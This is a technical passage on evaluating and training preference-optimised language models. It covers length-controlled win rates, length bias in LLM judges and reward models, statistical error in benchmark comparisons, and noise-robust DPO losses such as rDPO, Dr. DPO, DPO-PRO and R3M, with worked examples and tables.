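- d is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d over all instructions. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts.
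- γ_x measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ how much that matters for the tested model.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard, then fitted θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged. The last step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions that remain:

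length-controlled win rate = average over x of σ( θ + ψ · γ_x ).

For example, take three instructions of average difficulty, so that γ_x is zero, and let θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8.

| d/s | Predicted win probability | With the length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.45 |

At equal length, the tested model would beat the baseline only 45% of the time, even though its raw win rate of 51% suggests it is slightly better. The regression can separate the effect of quality (θ) from that of length (φ) only because the length difference varies between instructions. If the tested model's answers were all longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the data could not show whether its wins came from quality or length.

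On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the range of win rates a model could get by being asked for concise or detailed answers from 23–64% to 42–52%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The win rate of one DPO-trained model, whose answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%.

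### What the adjustment misses

Longer answers sometimes win because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, while information mass is the amount of information in an answer and does depend on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass, so setting the length term to zero can remove credit for useful detail as well as for padding. The paper also proposes AdapAlpaca, which compares answers with reference answers of similar length instead of correcting the score afterwards.

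The regression can also attribute the effect of poor quality to length. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because every bad answer was also short. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

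Finally, φ is a single number for each model, so the adjustment cannot distinguish prompts that need a long answer from those that don't. It also doesn't correct for other superficial features such as formatting.

Despite these gaps, the length-controlled win rate is still common in 2026. *SP^2DPO* (2026) follows the official procedure on all 805 prompts. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the measure to translation and gives a minimum of about 400 items per comparison. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark of harder prompts, has its own length control, which adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry model that turns verdicts into scores. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this benchmark and its length control to compare a length-controlled training method with one that rewards quality alone. The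 methods scored 17.3 and 16.6 on hard prompts, each with an error margin of more than a point, so the test could not separate them.

### Judges with a preference for length

Length bias varies by judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. He scored each model by the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five, by correlating the length difference with the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs.

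| Judge | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The first column is hard to reconcile with Norman and colleagues' conclusion that length bias is now small. Padded pairs test a judge's length bias better than ordinary pairs do, because they hold the content fixed. In ordinary pairs the answers also differ in quality, so a correlation near zero could mean that the effects of length and quality cancel out.

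With only 50 pairs, the standard error of Soumik's scores is up to 0.14. The preference for padding is clear for Llama and Gemini Pro and borderline for Gemini Flash, while the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. All five judges usually favoured longer answers when the length was useful, choosing a complete answer over a truncated one in 88–100% of cases.

Soumik also found that four of the five judges had a stronger preference for markdown formatting than for length. A DPO model that learns to add headings and bullet points could therefore score higher with these judges even after length control.

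Reward models can be biased towards or against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to mathematics questions, each pairing an incorrect answer with either a concise or a wordy correct one. An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalised them. One of the five is the model Luo and colleagues used as their judge. A judge that penalises length would overrate any method that shortens answers, so a raw win rate from a reward model needs the same scrutiny as one from a chat model.

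*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* tries to correct length bias by estimating the average reward of answers of similar length and subtracting it from each answer's reward. This improved scores on a standard benchmark by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models. Fein and colleagues caution that such corrections target an average over all prompts and may not remove the bias when a reward model chooses among several answers to one prompt.

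### How large a difference has to be

If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, if a small model wins 7% of its 805 AlpacaEval comparisons with a much stronger baseline, the standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93/805), or 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.2% to 8.8%.

| Win rate | Standard error, 805 prompts | Standard error, 2,000 prompts |
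|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

These figures fit the 1–2% that *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports for its evaluations.

Now suppose a second model wins 9%. If the two models answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.35 points, and a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. But both models normally answer the same prompts, and some prompts are easier to win than others. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by looking only at the prompts on which the outcomes differ. If only the second model wins on a share b of prompts and only the first wins on a share c, the difference is b − c and its standard error is

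√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ).

If both models win on the same 5% of prompts, then b is 4% and c is 2%. The standard error falls to 0.86 points, so the 2-point gap is now 2.3 standard errors. Pairing helps only when the models tend to win on the same prompts. If they never did, b would be 9% and c 7%, and the standard error would be 1.4 points.

The judge also adds some noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ten models on AlpacaEval ten times, at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. On average, two runs disagreed on 5.3% of comparisons, but no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it. In a paired analysis, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be reliable, and a perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number unresolved. More prompts would therefore help more than repeated judging.

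A second judge is also worth adding. Of 15 rankings that Ayyagari expected to hold, 12 held in every re-run of Gemini, but only eight held with every judge.

These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which differs a good deal between studies. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, while those in Luo and colleagues' test ranged from 0.2 to 2.9. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points and a developer averages three seeds, the 0.9-point error from the example above grows to √(0.9² + 1.5²/3), or about 1.2 points. Adding prompts reduces only the first term, and adding seeds reduces only the second. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the true standard deviation, since its 95% interval runs from about half the observed value to six times it.

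### What to report for every run

- The raw and length-controlled win rates, each with its standard error, and a paired comparison with DPO. For the length-controlled rate, the simplest approach is to resample the prompts many times and refit the regression each time.
- The mean answer length in tokens, for the trained model and the reference model. A test of unnecessary length is a useful addition. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, use 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough, and count the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer.
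- The KL divergence on answers sampled from the trained model. The chosen and rejected answers in the dataset can't replace these samples, because drift often involves answers that the data never covered. Longer answers have more tokens over which to accumulate divergence, so a figure per token belongs beside the total. At 0.1 per token, an answer of 150 tokens contributes 15 and one of 300 tokens contributes 30.
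- Accuracy on clean pairs, meaning the share of trusted pairs to which the model gives a positive margin. This can move separately from the win rate, and in Luo and colleagues' test it fell slightly for two methods whose win rates beat DPO's. Splitting the pairs by whether the better answer is the longer one shows whether the model has learned to use length as a shortcut. An accuracy of 80% on one group and 60% on the other would be a warning even if the average looked good.
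- The result of each seed, along with the number of settings tried for each method. An average over seeds can hide a method that usually works well but occasionally fails badly.

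## Correcting the loss with one flip rate for the whole dataset

Conservative DPO and robust DPO both assume that preference labels are flipped at random, and both correct for this with one extra number, the flip rate ε. But they change the gradient in opposite directions, and only robust DPO is designed to recover the true preferences.

### Two losses from one assumption

For a pair with margin m, plain DPO gives the recorded label a probability of σ(m). If annotators flip a share ε of the labels, that probability becomes

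(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m).

The direct correction would be to minimise −log of this expression. Conservative DPO minimises a simpler upper bound. Let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss for the label as recorded, so that L(−m) is the loss for the reversed label. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the exact loss is never larger than

(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m).

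Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed this loss in 2023. It is the same as label smoothing, an older classification technique in which the training target is 1 − ε instead of 1.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan started from a different requirement in *Provably Robust DPO*. They wanted a loss f whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the true label. If the model has a margin m in favour of the truly preferred answer, the loss is f(m) when the label is correct and f(−m) when it is wrong. The same must hold with the two answers swapped, which gives two equations:

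(1 − ε) · f(m) + ε · f(−m) = L(m)

(1 − ε) · f(−m) + ε · f(m) = L(−m).

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, removes f(−m) and leaves

f(m) = [ (1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the loss of robust DPO, or rDPO. For example, if ε = 0.2 and m = 1, then L(1) = 0.31 and L(−1) = 1.31. The rDPO loss is −0.02 if the label is correct and 1.65 if it is flipped. The average, 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, is 0.31, the same as the loss on clean labels. The average is 0.51 for plain DPO and 0.63 for conservative DPO, so conservative DPO is further from the clean loss than plain DPO, which makes no correction.

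A biased loss can still have its minimum at the true preferences. With unlimited data, minimising the exact loss that conservative DPO approximates would also recover them, but the approximation moves the minimum.

### Opposite changes to the gradient

Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, both losses reduce to the DPO loss plus a term proportional to the margin:

conservative DPO: L(m) + ε · m

rDPO: L(m) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · m.

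The gradient weight is therefore σ(−m) − ε for conservative DPO and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. At ε = 0.2 the weights are:

| Margin m | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.34 |

The conservative DPO loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is log 4 or about 1.39 here, so training pulls larger margins back down. The rDPO weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The rDPO loss is about −3.3 at m = 10 and −10 at m = 30, and it has no lower bound.

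The constant part of the rDPO weight can be understood from the earlier case of many comparable pairs on which everyone prefers the same answer. Correct and flipped pairs push the model's margin M for that answer in opposite directions, each with the same extra 0.33. There are more correct pairs, so these extra pushes don't fully cancel, and the net push is exactly σ(−M), the weight that plain DPO would have on clean labels.

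The same sum for conservative DPO gives σ(−M) − 2ε(1 − ε), which reaches zero at M = 0.75. This corresponds to a preference of 68%, compared with 80% for plain DPO, because conservative DPO shrinks a preference that the flips have already shrunk. However, it also limits how closely the model can fit any single label, which helps if the model starts to memorise pairs.

### Training length and drift

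Memorisation is a bigger problem for rDPO. Its extra pushes cancel only while correct and flipped pairs move the model along the same direction. A large model that sees the same data several times can learn each pair separately, so the pushes no longer cancel. A flipped pair loses its influence under plain DPO once the model has memorised it, but under rDPO every pair keeps a weight of at least 0.33, and the margins grow until training ends.

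The rDPO loss can fall forever, so the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule determine where rDPO stops. A falling loss is also no evidence of progress. A developer should use few passes through the data, save checkpoints often and track the KL divergence on sampled answers.

The margin can also grow while both answers become less probable, as under plain DPO. Conservative DPO limits the gap between the two log-ratios (to 13.9 at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2), but both log-ratios can still fall together. Either loss therefore still needs a separate control on drift.

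### The original experiments

*Provably Robust DPO* tests both losses on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and flipped 40% of the labels. The average score, with a maximum of 1, was:

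| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Conservative DPO's poor result fits the calculation above. At ε = 0.4, it reduces even a unanimous preference to 52%, so the model has almost no preference left to learn.

The result for rDPO is impressive, but the task suits it. More positive text is always better here, so a model that goes too far in that direction is not penalised. Training was also short, at 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data. The experiment was therefore very unlikely to reveal problems caused by the loss having no lower bound.

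The second task used the Anthropic HH dialogues without added flips. The true flip rate was unknown, so the researchers tried ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on a subset of the test set. They then measured how much each method raised the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers.

| Model and judge | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
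| GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama-2-13B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The order is the same in both rows. However, the win rates have no length control or error estimates, and choosing ε on test data gives rDPO a small advantage.

### How many more pairs noisy labels require

*Provably Robust DPO* also proves a bound on how far an rDPO model can fall short of the best one. The theorem concerns log-linear models, in which a linear function of d parameters determines an answer's probability. With n preference pairs, the shortfall in average reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

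1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n).

The constant depends on β, how large the margins can get, and how well the reference model's answers cover the features that matter. To keep the same guarantee when labels are noisy, the number of pairs n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

These factors are more useful than the bound, which is not very informative for a language model with billions of parameters. For neural networks, the bound includes an error that more data does not remove. The proof also assumes that the parameters stay within a fixed range, which rules out the margins that grow without limit that rDPO allows in practice.

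Im and Li find the same factor for DPO without any correction. In their model, the internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. The guarantee of near-zero error holds as long as ε is below one half by at least a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log n / n) and is larger when the clusters are spread out. When the clusters are hard to separate, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

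The two results measure different things. Im and Li count only how often the model puts two answers in the wrong order, and random flips don't change the order on average. Correcting the loss can restore the strength of a preference, but not the information that the flips destroyed.

They tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about willingness to make acausal trades (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate) and desire to remove safety precautions. They used flip rates from 0% to 50%, with ten runs at each. The average representations of agreeing and disagreeing statements were 18.3 apart for acausal trades and 5.1 apart for safety precautions, and the model stayed accurate up to a higher flip rate on acausal trades. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both behaviours more widely and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated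 them less and was less robust.

Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware loss if the separation is small. Their theory doesn't cover noise-aware losses, so it gives no estimate of how much they would help.

### Choosing the flip rate

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists both losses as options in TRL, a software library for training language models. The label smoothing setting sets ε for both, with a range of 0 to 0.5 and a default of 0. Developers should check which loss is selected, because raising ε weakens the push on every pair under conservative DPO but strengthens it under rDPO.

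*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that ε values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. The audits described earlier found disagreement well above that range, including 37% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. But the Bradley-Terry model already allows for errors on close pairs, so ε should count only the flips beyond those and should be lower than the rate at which labels contradict an expert. This may be why 0.1 worked best on the Anthropic data.

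When one answer in a pair is obviously better, the Bradley-Terry model predicts almost no errors. Nearly all the wrong labels on such pairs are therefore extra flips, so their share of the labels estimates ε. If 60 of 500 such labels are wrong, ε is about 0.12. This estimate assumes that annotators make random flips as often on easy pairs as on hard ones.

A developer without trusted labels can compare several values of ε by their accuracy on held-out pairs. Random flips in those pairs shrink the differences in accuracy between models but keep their order. At a flip rate of 20%, true accuracies of 70% and 72% would be measured as 62.0% and 63.2%, so the held-out set has to be large enough to detect the smaller difference. The DPO loss on held-out noisy labels is a poor criterion for choosing ε, because a model that reproduces the noise minimises it.

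A wrong guess at the flip rate can badly distort the preference that rDPO learns. In the earlier example, a 20% flip rate turns a true preference of 90% into 74%. With an assumed rate e, rDPO learns a preference of (0.74 − e)/(1 − 2e). Setting e to the true rate of 0.2 recovers the 90% preference, which corresponds to a margin of 2.20.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference learned by rDPO | rDPO margin | Conservative DPO margin |
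|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | above 100% | no limit | 0.39 |

Underestimating the flip rate ε in rDPO leaves some of the distortion from flipped labels in place, while overestimating it by only 6 percentage points makes the margin grow without limit, even with unlimited data. An audit of 200 trusted pairs can be off by nearly that much, so it is safer to set ε towards the lower end of the estimated range. In conservative DPO, overestimating ε only makes the model learn a smaller margin.

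A single flip rate can't be right for every pair if the rate depends on the answers. When Luo and colleagues simulated such flips, a method that weights each pair separately had the lowest error of the methods tested.

### Dr. DPO

Some methods avoid estimating ε altogether. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which replaces the average of the DPO losses with

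−β′ · log( average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′) ).

β′ controls how unequally training weights the pairs, and a very large β′ gives plain DPO. At the default of 1, training maximises the average probability that the model assigns to the recorded labels, whereas plain DPO maximises the average log-probability. A single label with a probability near zero can dominate the average log-probability but has little effect on the average probability.

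In the gradient, Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity over all pairs. At β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to σ(m) · σ(−m), which is 0.25 at m = 0 and 0.05 at m = ±3. A flipped pair at −3 therefore counts as much as a correct pair at 3, whereas in standard DPO it counts twenty times as much. Difficult pairs with correct labels lose influence in the same way.

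Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising against the worst case. Distributionally robust optimisation, the framework they build on, usually does this by giving more weight to the examples with the highest loss. Their formula instead gives more weight to the pairs that the model already fits, so it is closer to optimising for the best case. This is sensible if most labels are right and the model has learned from them. But if the model has picked up a systematic error, such as a preference for length, the pairs that contradict that error lose weight.

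They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on the Anthropic HH data with up to 40% of the labels flipped at random. Accuracy below is the percentage of test pairs that the model orders as labelled. Win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% added | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% added |
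|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO has the best score in every column, and its accuracy lead over DPO is fairly steady across flip rates. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's win rate rises five points when 40% of the labels are wrong, while its accuracy drops by more than seven. A robust loss can limit the harm from flipped labels, but it has no obvious way to benefit from them. Differences between runs or in answer length, which the comparison doesn't control for, could account for the gain.

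Greater drift doesn't explain it. At 40% flips, the KL divergence was 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO. In a separate test on film reviews, Wu and colleagues found that flipped labels slowed the growth of DPO's KL divergence over one pass through the data, so noise does not always increase drift, at least in short runs.

### DPO-PRO

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, hedge only against errors in the preference probability. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the probability that the chosen answer is better. This can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to an AI judge or a reward model's scores. Training then uses whichever probability p makes the loss largest within the range

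q − √(ρ · q(1 − q)) ≤ p ≤ q + √(ρ · q(1 − q)),

cut off at 0 and 1. The setting ρ controls the width of the range. If the model's margin is positive, the worst case is the lower end, and if it is negative, the upper end. The loss for the pair is p · L(m) + (1 − p) · L(−m). Except where the cut-off applies, this equals the loss at q plus a penalty of √(ρ · q(1 − q)) · |m|.

The penalty is largest when the preference is uncertain. With ρ = 0.1, a 95% preference gives a target margin of 2.00 instead of 2.94, and a 70% preference gives 0.22 instead of 0.85. For any preference between 35% and 65%, the target margin is zero, so the model doesn't learn from the pair which answer is better.

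With ordinary labels, q is 1 and the penalty vanishes, leaving plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε, but ε then has to be guessed again. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) hedges against errors in rankings of several answers, using a different measure of distance. For two answers and a positive margin, its loss is exactly conservative DPO with the size of the hedge in place of ε, so hedging against a wrong label is closely related to smoothing the label.

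Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the true preference probabilities, which they then mixed with their reverse to simulate flips. The win rates (%) against the dataset's chosen answers were:

| Method | Reward model, no flips | Reward model, 30% | GPT-4o-mini, no flips | GPT-4o-mini, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
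| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 43.2 | 35.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 33.5 |

The paper states that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level when the reward model is the judge. But in its own figures for 30% flips, Dr. DPO is ahead and DPO-PRO is slightly behind plain DPO. This may be because flipping 30% of labels reduces a clear preference of 90% to 66%, and the hedge in the formula, at ρ = 0.1, then removes nearly all of the preference that remains.

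DPO-PRO came out ahead at a flip rate of 60%, but most labels are wrong at that rate, so a method can do better by learning less from them.

The drop in performance on clean data was much larger in a second task, in which Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme. The functions determined which mothers would get health workers' limited phone calls. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of resulting policies ten times to estimate q, and Kim and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.1. Without flips, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% flips, the order reversed, and DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%.

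The hedge lowered the score by about 20 points on clean labels and raised it by about 19 on noisy ones. However, both robust methods scored far higher with noise than without it, which suggests large random variation, and the results have no error estimates. The UltraFeedback results suggest a smaller loss on clean labels. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and no flips, DPO-PRO scored 3.4 points below plain DPO at ρ = 0.1 but only half a point below it at ρ = 0.008.

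## Adding a noise term to each preference pair

A single flip rate applies equally to obvious mistakes and close calls. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) instead add a separate noise term ξ to each pair's margin. They designed their method, R3M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF), for reward models and then extended it to DPO.

R3M models the probability of the recorded label as σ(m + ξ), where m is the margin and ξ is the noise term. Suppose a pair has a margin of −3, so that plain DPO gives its label a probability of 5%. DPO can raise that probability only by changing the language model. R3M can also raise it by changing ξ, and ξ = 5 would bring it to 88% with the language model unchanged.

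If noise terms were free, R3M could explain every label as noise and learn nothing. Each unit of noise therefore costs λ, the noise penalty, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ(m + ξ) + λ · |ξ|.

A penalty on the absolute value leaves many terms at exactly zero, which suits a dataset in which only a few labels are wrong.

In the original probability model, Bukharin and colleagues add ξ in favour of whichever answer the annotator chose, so the probabilities of the two possible labels don't sum to 1. Chen and colleagues, who later combined the noise term with corrections for length and drift, fixed this error by tying the sign of ξ to one particular answer. The fix doesn't affect training, because the penalty doesn't depend on the sign of ξ.

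### Solving for the noise term

A negative ξ would make the label less probable and still cost something, so the best ξ is zero or positive. When ξ is positive, increasing it slightly changes the loss at the rate

λ − σ(−(m + ξ)).

The first part is the price and the second is the gain from fitting the label better, which shrinks as ξ grows. If σ(−m) is no larger than λ, even the first small increase costs more than it gains, and ξ stays at zero. Otherwise ξ grows until the gain equals the price, at σ(−(m + ξ)) = λ. Solving this for m + ξ gives log(1/λ − 1), so

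ξ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 ).

A pair gets a nonzero noise term when its margin m is below the threshold c = log(1/λ − 1), where λ is the penalty on the noise terms. Since σ(−m) is always below 1, a penalty of 1 or more keeps every noise term at zero and leaves plain DPO.

### A cap on the gradient weight

Putting the solution back into the loss removes ξ altogether. Above the threshold, the loss is the ordinary −log σ(m). Below it, m + ξ always equals c, and the loss becomes

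−log(1 − λ) + λ · (c − m).

This is linear in m with slope −λ. The gradient weight of a pair is therefore the smaller of σ(−m) and λ, so R3M is DPO with each pair's weight capped at λ.

Bukharin and colleagues describe the training as alternating between computing ξ from the current margin and updating the model with ξ held fixed. With ξ at its best value, a pair below the threshold has a weight of σ(−c), which is λ, so the update is the same as a step on the capped loss. A developer doesn't need to store a noise term for each pair, and can list the suspect pairs after training by computing every margin once and picking out those below c.

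| Margin m | DPO weight | ξ at λ = 0.7 | Weight at λ = 0.7 | ξ at λ = 0.1 | Weight at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 2.15 | 0.70 | 5.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.7 the threshold is −0.85, so the cap affects only pairs whose labels the model contradicts fairly strongly. Its effect is also mild, since a flipped pair at −3 still counts as much as about 15 correct pairs at 3, compared with 20 under plain DPO.

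At λ = 0.1 the threshold is 2.2, and a pair avoids the cap only if the model gives its label a probability of at least 90%. All margins are zero when training starts, so every pair begins as an outlier with the same weight of 0.1. Every pair also begins as an outlier at any other λ below 0.5, because the threshold is then above zero.

A wrong label continues to affect training with weight λ, however strongly the model's preference contradicts it. Under Dr. DPO, the weight of such a pair falls back towards zero instead.

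### How the cap changes the learned preference

The noise term's effect on randomly flipped labels follows from the earlier case of many comparable pairs. Let q be the share of labels that favour the better answer, and M the model's margin for it. Training stalls when the gradients from the two groups of labels cancel. Once the minority labels have reached the cap, this happens at σ(−M) = λ · (1 − q)/q, so the learned preference is 1 − λ · (1 − q)/q.

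| Share of labels for the better answer | DPO | R3M, λ = 0.7 | R3M, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 90% |
| 74% | 74% | 75% | 96% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 99% |

The 74% row is the earlier example of a true 90% preference with a fifth of the labels flipped. R3M learns 75% at λ = 0.7 and 96% at λ = 0.1, whereas robust DPO with the right flip rate recovers the 90%. At λ = 0.7, R3M behaves exactly like DPO for any preference between 30% and 70%. At λ = 0.1, it turns every majority into a preference of at least 90%. If annotators chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model trained with that setting would learn to prefer it 92% of the time.

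Menon, Rawat and colleagues had already studied the same capped loss in ordinary classification in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020). They prove that it still ranks the classes correctly when the labels are clean, and that the model's scores can be converted back into probabilities if the cap is high enough, which for the logistic loss means at least 0.5. With a lower cap, the scores jump as a label's share crosses 50%. At λ = 0.1, for example, R3M would learn 10% from a 49% share and 90% from a 51% share.

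Their main result is less favourable to R3M. For any cap, there are datasets that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but after random label flips, the classifier that minimises the capped loss does no better than guessing. The cap limits only the gradient weight. The full gradient also depends on how strongly the model's parameters affect the two answers' probabilities, so an unusual pair can still dominate if that effect is large.

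To fix this, Menon and colleagues cap only the logarithm inside the loss. The weight of a strongly contradicted example is then proportional to σ(m) · σ(−m), the same shape as Dr. DPO's at its default setting. They prove a limit on how much random label flips can harm this version.

### Origins in regression

Statisticians used the same device much earlier to find outliers in linear regression. In a mean-shift model, each observation is the sum of the model's prediction, random error and its own shift ξ, which is zero for ordinary observations. With a residual e, the difference between the observation and the prediction, the fit minimises

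½ · (e − ξ)² + λ · |ξ|.

If |e| is at most λ, the best shift is zero and the loss is ½e². Otherwise the best shift reduces the residual to size λ, and the loss is λ · |e| − λ²/2. This is the Huber loss, a standard way to limit the influence of outliers. R3M's capped loss is the logistic counterpart of the Huber loss. According to *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023), Sardy and colleagues were the first to point out the link between penalised shifts and the Huber loss, in 2001.

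She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, found that this penalty "fails to deliver a robust estimator". On an artificial dataset of 75 observations, the first ten of them outliers, it missed all ten and flagged observations 11 to 14, which are sound. No choice of λ fixed this. The outliers had pulled the fit so far towards themselves that they looked normal and sound observations looked like outliers.

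Like Dr. DPO, R3M could perform poorly when labelling errors are systematic. If the model has learned to prefer longer answers, R3M gives less weight to correct labels that favour shorter ones.

She and Owen replaced the penalty with one that stops growing once a shift is large, so a clear outlier has no influence on the fit. This version found exactly the ten outliers. But the problem is no longer convex, so the result can depend on where the fit starts, and they generally start from a separate robust estimate.

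Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, applied the shifts to wrong labels in classification, with the same loss that R3M uses. She compared this with an older model that estimates one flip rate for each class. In two of her simulations, each with 500 training examples, the accuracies (%) were:

| Labels flipped | Standard | Flip rate per class | Shift per example |
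|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of one class, at random | 79.6 | 87.1 | 81.1 |
| All examples at the far end of one class | 87.1 | 91.2 | 91.7 |

The flip-rate model did much better than the per-example shifts when the flips were random, as its assumptions would suggest, but the shifts did about as well when the errors were concentrated on clear cases. Tibshirani also found that the shifts help less when the errors lie close to the boundary between the classes, where logistic regression is already robust to them.

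The order changed on real text, where the task was to recognise people's names in news articles after training on labels from a crowdworker of average reliability. The shifts raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 81.2 to 83.2, while the flip-rate model stayed at 81.2. Its estimated flip rates had fallen to zero, probably because the classifier had enough features to fit the wrong labels directly.

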